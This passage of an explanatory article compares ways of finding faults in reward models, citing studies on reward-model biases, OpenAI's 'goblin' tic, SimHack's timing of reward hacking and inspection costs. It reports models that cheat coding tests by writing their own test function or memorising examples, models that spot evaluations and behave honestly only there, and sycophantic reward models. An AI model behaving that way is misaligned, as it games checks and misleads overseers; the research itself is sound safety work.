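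The same problem affects ordinary tests of behaviour. If a reward-seeking model infers that a test is likely to reward honesty, it will probably be honest there, even if its training rewarded lying. Højmark and colleagues give examples of models identifying such tests, which is one reason they changed the models' beliefs through fine-tuning instead of stating the grader's preferences in the prompt.

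The result may not generalise far, since it comes from one training run and mostly short coding tasks. The fine-tuning may also have changed more than the intended beliefs. But across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during training, while its choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and company leadership, changed much less, so the late version was not just more easily influenced by documents in general. The method also gave sensible results on two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks where they learned to cheat. In one of them, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 in the original model.

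Direct inspection can show what the grader rewards. An inspector could score a transcript in which the model breaks its promise and passes the tests, then one in which it keeps the promise and admits that it couldn't finish. If the first scores higher, the reward has a serious fault, however honest the model seems in tests. If the second scores higher, the policy may still be honest only because the grader rewards honesty. Checking for that requires an experiment on the policy, and Højmark and colleagues warn that their experiment may stop working if future models notice that someone has altered their beliefs.

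## Which check finds faults sooner, and at what cost

A developer can inspect a reward before training any policy on it, but inspection may not find faults sooner than watching the policy, because the developer has to know what to look for. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) gives a good example.

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and the company began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked colleagues to include those words in the check. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%, but nobody was very worried.

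The creatures became more common still with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found the cause. Most of the goblins came from a "Nerdy" personality that users could select. It produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as ChatGPT's other responses. OpenAI then used its coding agent, Codex, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. The reward for sounding nerdy tended to score the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before anyone found the cause. It also mentioned goblins often, so OpenAI added an instruction to its prompt in Codex to suppress them.

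Comparing the scores was simple and required no new training. OpenAI could have run a similar comparison as soon as the reward existed, probably months earlier, but nobody had a reason to check for goblins until a trained model kept mentioning them. The model's behaviour also showed where to look, since the mentions were concentrated in a personality that had its own reward.

The 76.2% doesn't prove that the reward favoured the words themselves, because outputs that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to encourage playfulness. A paired probe that scored the same output with "goblin" and with a duller word would show whether the word itself raised the reward.

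Inspecting the reward also couldn't have shown how far the habit would spread. OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the prompt. Some of the model's outputs then became training examples for later models. When OpenAI searched GPT-5.5's training data, it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

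### Can inspection find its own questions?

An inspector needs a way to make a short list of plausible faults to test. Testing all 20,000 words in a dictionary with a 5% false-positive rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms, and many of the real preferences it found would be harmless.

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) used a language model to propose possible biases and repeatedly refine them. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favoured responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. An inspector might have thought to test for made-up content, but probably not for extra spaces.

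He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained language models to explain a reward model's scores. The explainer receives a prompt and two responses, along with which one the reward model scored higher, and suggests features that might account for the difference in scores. Another model then tests each suggestion by editing both responses. Adding the feature to the lower-scoring response should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring one should lower that score. Suggestions that pass both tests become good examples for a further round of training, and those that fail become bad examples.

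After this training, between 38% and 48% of the explanations passed both tests, depending on the explainer and the reward model. For GPT-4o without special training, the figure was 35% to 38%. Any change in the right direction counts as a pass, however small. If the edits moved scores up or down at random, a quarter of the explanations would pass both tests, so some of the successes are probably luck.

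To look for biases, He and colleagues sampled 50 response pairs for each reward model. They kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and the reward model had disagreed with a human about which response was better. For RM-Mistral-7B, another language model condensed the survivors into six candidate biases:

- padding
- polished language
- repeating the user's own details
- straying into neighbouring topics
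- assertive wording
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

The differences can be tiny. Their example of assertive wording changes "can expect" to "should expect".

He and colleagues checked the six biases by trying to remove them. They inserted each bias into the worse response of ordinary preference pairs, then trained the reward model to keep preferring the better response. RM-Mistral-7B's score on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2 to 78.7. The same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so about 70% of the gain didn't depend on knowing the biases. The targeted data had a larger advantage over ordinary data on JudgeBiasBench, where it raised the score from 69.0 to 74.5 and ordinary data raised it to 70.1. The researchers didn't train a policy on any of these rewards, so their results don't show whether the biases would affect one.

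A sample of 50 pairs is also likely to miss rare features. If 1% of pairs mention a goblin, there is about a 60% chance that none of the 50 does, and the explainer can't identify a feature that isn't in its sample. A policy trained on the reward produces the rewarded feature more often, so the explainer would be more likely to identify it in pairs drawn from that policy.

Inspection can start before there is a reward model, because the preference data already exist. *UNMASK* (2026) describes an automated search of the comparisons in RewardBench 2 for features that predict which response in a pair is preferred. In the safety questions, apologetic refusals predicted the preference almost every time they appeared. In the maths questions, a didactic opening was a better predictor than correctness. A reward model trained on similar data could learn these shortcuts, and one that had already learned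 them would score higher on the benchmark than it should. Some of the features may be legitimate, since refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request.

### Starting from a list of known biases

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, decided in advance which biases to look for, then measured them in five reward models. Four were close to the best available, and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa.

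| Bias | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Compare a wrong maths answer with a correct one of about 170 or 480 words | The older model favoured the long version, and several newer ones penalised it |
| Uncertainty | Add "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer | Accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% |
| Position | Move the correct answer among several options | Results varied by 2% to 28% between positions |
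| Agreement | Have the user suggest a wrong answer to a question the reward model otherwise gets right | The reward model sided with the user 24% to 63% of the time |
| Model style | Correlate scores with how typical a response is of a particular language model | Correlations averaged about 0.1 in size, but some were between 0.2 and 0.4 |

The length result shows how a check can go out of date. Developers knew reward models favored long answers, so they curated the training data for newer models to prevent this bias. Some of those newer models score a short wrong answer above a long correct one. An inspector who looked only for the original bias would have concluded the problem was solved.

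To test whether they had found the cause of a bias, Fein and colleagues tried to remove it from the network. They took the reward model's final internal vectors for responses with a feature, such as verbosity, and for responses without it. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $p$. They then removed whatever part of a response's vector $h$ lay along $p$. Since the reward head calculates $r = w \cdot h + b$, this changes the score to

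$$r_{\text{new}} = r - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p).$$

For example, if $w = (2, 1)$, $b = 0$ and $h = (3, 4)$, the score is 10. If $p = (0, 1)$ is the verbosity direction, then 4 of those points come from verbosity and the new score is 6.

The intervention reduced the biases related to length, uncertainty and position fairly well, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% at worst. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to each of 512 new prompts, removing the length direction cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.10 to 0.04. Agreement with the user was harder to fix, because making the reward models side less often with users who were wrong had side effects, such as making them side less often with users who were right.

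Fein and colleagues did not examine what policies learn from these biases. Their list of biases also depended heavily on earlier observations of behaviour. Researchers already knew that trained language models could be long-winded, overconfident and sycophantic, and that they favoured options in certain positions in a list. Model style is the clearest example of a bias they tested because of thinking about the reward model and its training data instead.

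### What the checks cost

These are the published figures for several of the checks. A GPU-hour here is one hour on one Nvidia A100 graphics processor.

| Check | Amount of work | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC, quick version (Gleave and colleagues) | 25 comparisons between rewards | 17 seconds |
| EPIC, full version (Gleave and colleagues) | The same 25 comparisons | 1 hour 52 minutes |
| Policy training (Gleave and colleagues) | 5 rewards, 3 policies each | 4 hours 6 minutes |
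| Training an explainer (He and colleagues) | 1 explainer with 4 or 8 billion parameters | About 3.5 GPU-hours |
| Policy training (*SimHack*) | 1 model with 0.6 billion parameters | About 13 GPU-hours |
| Policy training (*SimHack*) | 1 model with 4 billion parameters | About 49 GPU-hours |
| Policy training (*SimHack*) | All 325 runs | About 9,000 GPU-hours |

The first three rows come from the same task on one desktop computer, so they are the fairest comparison. The quick version of EPIC, the distance that ignores shaping and scale, was almost 900 times as fast as training policies. Its 95% confidence intervals were no wider than 0.023, which is precise enough to be useful. Direct comparison isn't always faster than training, though: Gleave and colleagues also tried a distance that searches for the closest equivalent reward, and it took more than eight hours.

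EPIC's advantage may not carry over to large reward models. It was measured on a task of moving a point along a line, with short handwritten reward formulas that a computer can evaluate almost instantly. The quick version pairs each of 4,096 sampled transitions with each of 4,096 other samples, which takes about 17 million reward calculations. Training 15 policies for a million steps each takes 15 million. (The paper's table lists 75 million, but the training time it reports is only enough for 15 policies.) If calculating the reward took up most of the computing time, even the quick version would take slightly longer than training. With a reward model that scored 100 inputs per second, it would take almost two days.

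Paired probes take much less computation than training a policy. A thousand pairs require 2,000 scores, whereas an average *SimHack* run generated about 59,000 responses, and generating a response usually takes far more computation than scoring one. Probes mainly require human time to think of a feature and write good pairs, though language models can now reduce that time. The 3.5 GPU-hours for an explainer do not include the commercial model that edited responses for 4,000 training pairs, or the human labels that He and colleagues used to identify biases.

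Reading rollouts also takes human time. Someone who spends a minute on each of 1,000 responses needs about 17 hours, and has to start again when the reward changes.

### One training run may not be enough

The *SimHack* experiments show how much the result of a rollout check can depend on chance. The researchers used coding tests as rewards, not learned reward models, and left one of two loopholes in the tests. One loophole let the model write its own test function and pass that instead of the real tests, and the other let it memorise the examples in the question. For each run, they recorded the *onset*, the first training step at which at least half of the responses exploited the loophole.

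Runs that differed only in their random seed reached the onset at very different times. The researchers ran each of eight training recipes ten times and used the median onset of five runs to predict the median of the other five. The prediction was off by 23.5% on average, and by 44.5% for one recipe. A developer who trains a single policy and stops before the onset could easily approve a faulty reward that a run with another seed would have exposed. If half of all runs reveal a fault in the time available, five runs leave about a 3% chance of missing it. For the 4-billion-parameter model, five runs would take about 245 GPU-hours.

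*Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas* (Zhong, 2026) gives a more extreme example from a toy experiment. A small language model rated its own answers during training, and those ratings were its reward. All 60 runs produced somewhat different personalities, ranging from blissful lover of the universe to party loyalist. Because the reward changed along with the model, small early differences could compound. A frozen reward should produce less variation.

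*SimHack* itself is a simulator that forecasts the onset before a run begins. It represents each coding problem by three probabilities, for a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At each simulated step, it draws some answers and then updates the probabilities for every problem, roughly as

$$\text{new probability} \propto \alpha \times \text{old probability} + \beta.$$

The number $\alpha$ strengthens or weakens what the model already does on that problem, and $\beta$ adds what it has learned from other problems. The simulator learns from a few real runs how to calculate both. The researchers fitted it to ten runs of the smaller model and used it to simulate 100 runs of the larger one for each recipe.

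The simulated median onset was off by 11.3% on average, less than half the error from five real runs of the same recipe. Five runs give a poor estimate of a median when runs vary this much, so the gap is less surprising than it sounds. Both methods had zero error on one of the eight recipes, presumably because hacking never took over before training ended. Without that recipe, the average errors would be about 13% for the simulation and 27% for the five runs.

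The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours, slightly less than three runs of the larger model. That figure excludes the sampling done before any simulation. To estimate the larger model's starting probabilities, the researchers sampled 1,024 answers from it for each of 992 problems. This produced about a million answers, as many as 17 average training runs generate, and could take more compute than the ten small runs. A developer can reuse the results for any number of recipes that start from the same model, so the simulator is most useful for comparing many recipes.

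The simulator is also useful only after someone has found the loophole and labeled the hacks in the reference runs, and finding the fault is usually the hard part with a learned reward.

The researchers used *SimHack* to choose four orderings of the training problems that delayed the onset of hacking by an average of 96.6%. This helps a developer who wants to train for longer before hacking takes over, but it also means that changing the order of the problems can make a flawed reward pass a test it would otherwise fail. Someone checking a reward should therefore choose a training setup that makes hacking start sooner. In these experiments, generating more responses per problem could bring hacking on sooner, and hacking also started relatively early when the easiest problems came first.

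### When to inspect first

Whether to inspect a reward before training on it depends on how much training costs and how often inspection finds real faults. Suppose inspection costs $c$ and a training run costs $C$. The reward has a fault with probability $p$, and inspection detects a fault with probability $d$. If the reward is sound, inspection raises a false alarm with probability $f$, and the developer wastes $a$ on fixing something that wasn't broken. Every fault that inspection catches saves a training run on a bad reward. Inspecting first is cheaper if

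$$c + (1-p)\,f\,a < p\,d\,C.$$

If $c = 2$, $C = 100$, $p = 0.3$, $d = 0.4$, $f = 0.1$ and $a = 10$, for example, the left side is $2 + 0.7 \times 0.1 \times 10 = 2.7$ and the right side is $0.3 \times 0.4 \times 100 = 12$. Inspection then saves an average of 9.3 per reward, even though it misses 60% of faults.

Out of 100 such rewards, 30 have a fault. Inspection catches 12 of them and raises 7 false alarms. The other 81 rewards pass, including 18 with a fault. Passing inspection therefore lowers a reward's chance of being faulty only from 30% to 22%. The developer has saved money but has hardly any more reason to trust a reward that passed, and still needs to train a policy and examine what it does.

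With the other numbers fixed, inspection saves more than it costs if it catches more than 9% of faults, if a training run costs more than 22.5, or if more than about 7% of rewards are faulty. It would not be worth doing for a small control task where training costs little more than inspection. Skipping it would be hard to justify for a large language model, where training can cost thousands of times as much as a set of paired probes.

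The least certain number is $d$, because nobody can count the faults that inspectors never thought of. A developer could estimate $d$ by planting faults in some rewards and counting how many the inspectors find. The estimate would probably be too high if the planted faults were easier to think of than faults like the goblins.

The formula also assumes that training would eventually expose every fault that inspection catches. Sometimes the fault doesn't show in the policy's behavior, or developers see a symptom and don't pursue it, and the faulty model reaches users. Suppose this happens with a fifth of the faults that inspection catches, and each costs 500 to deal with after release. Inspection then saves a further $0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.2 \times 500 = 12$ per reward, which doubles its benefit. OpenAI's goblins were mostly harmless, but they took two investigations to explain, and by then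 the next model was already learning from them.
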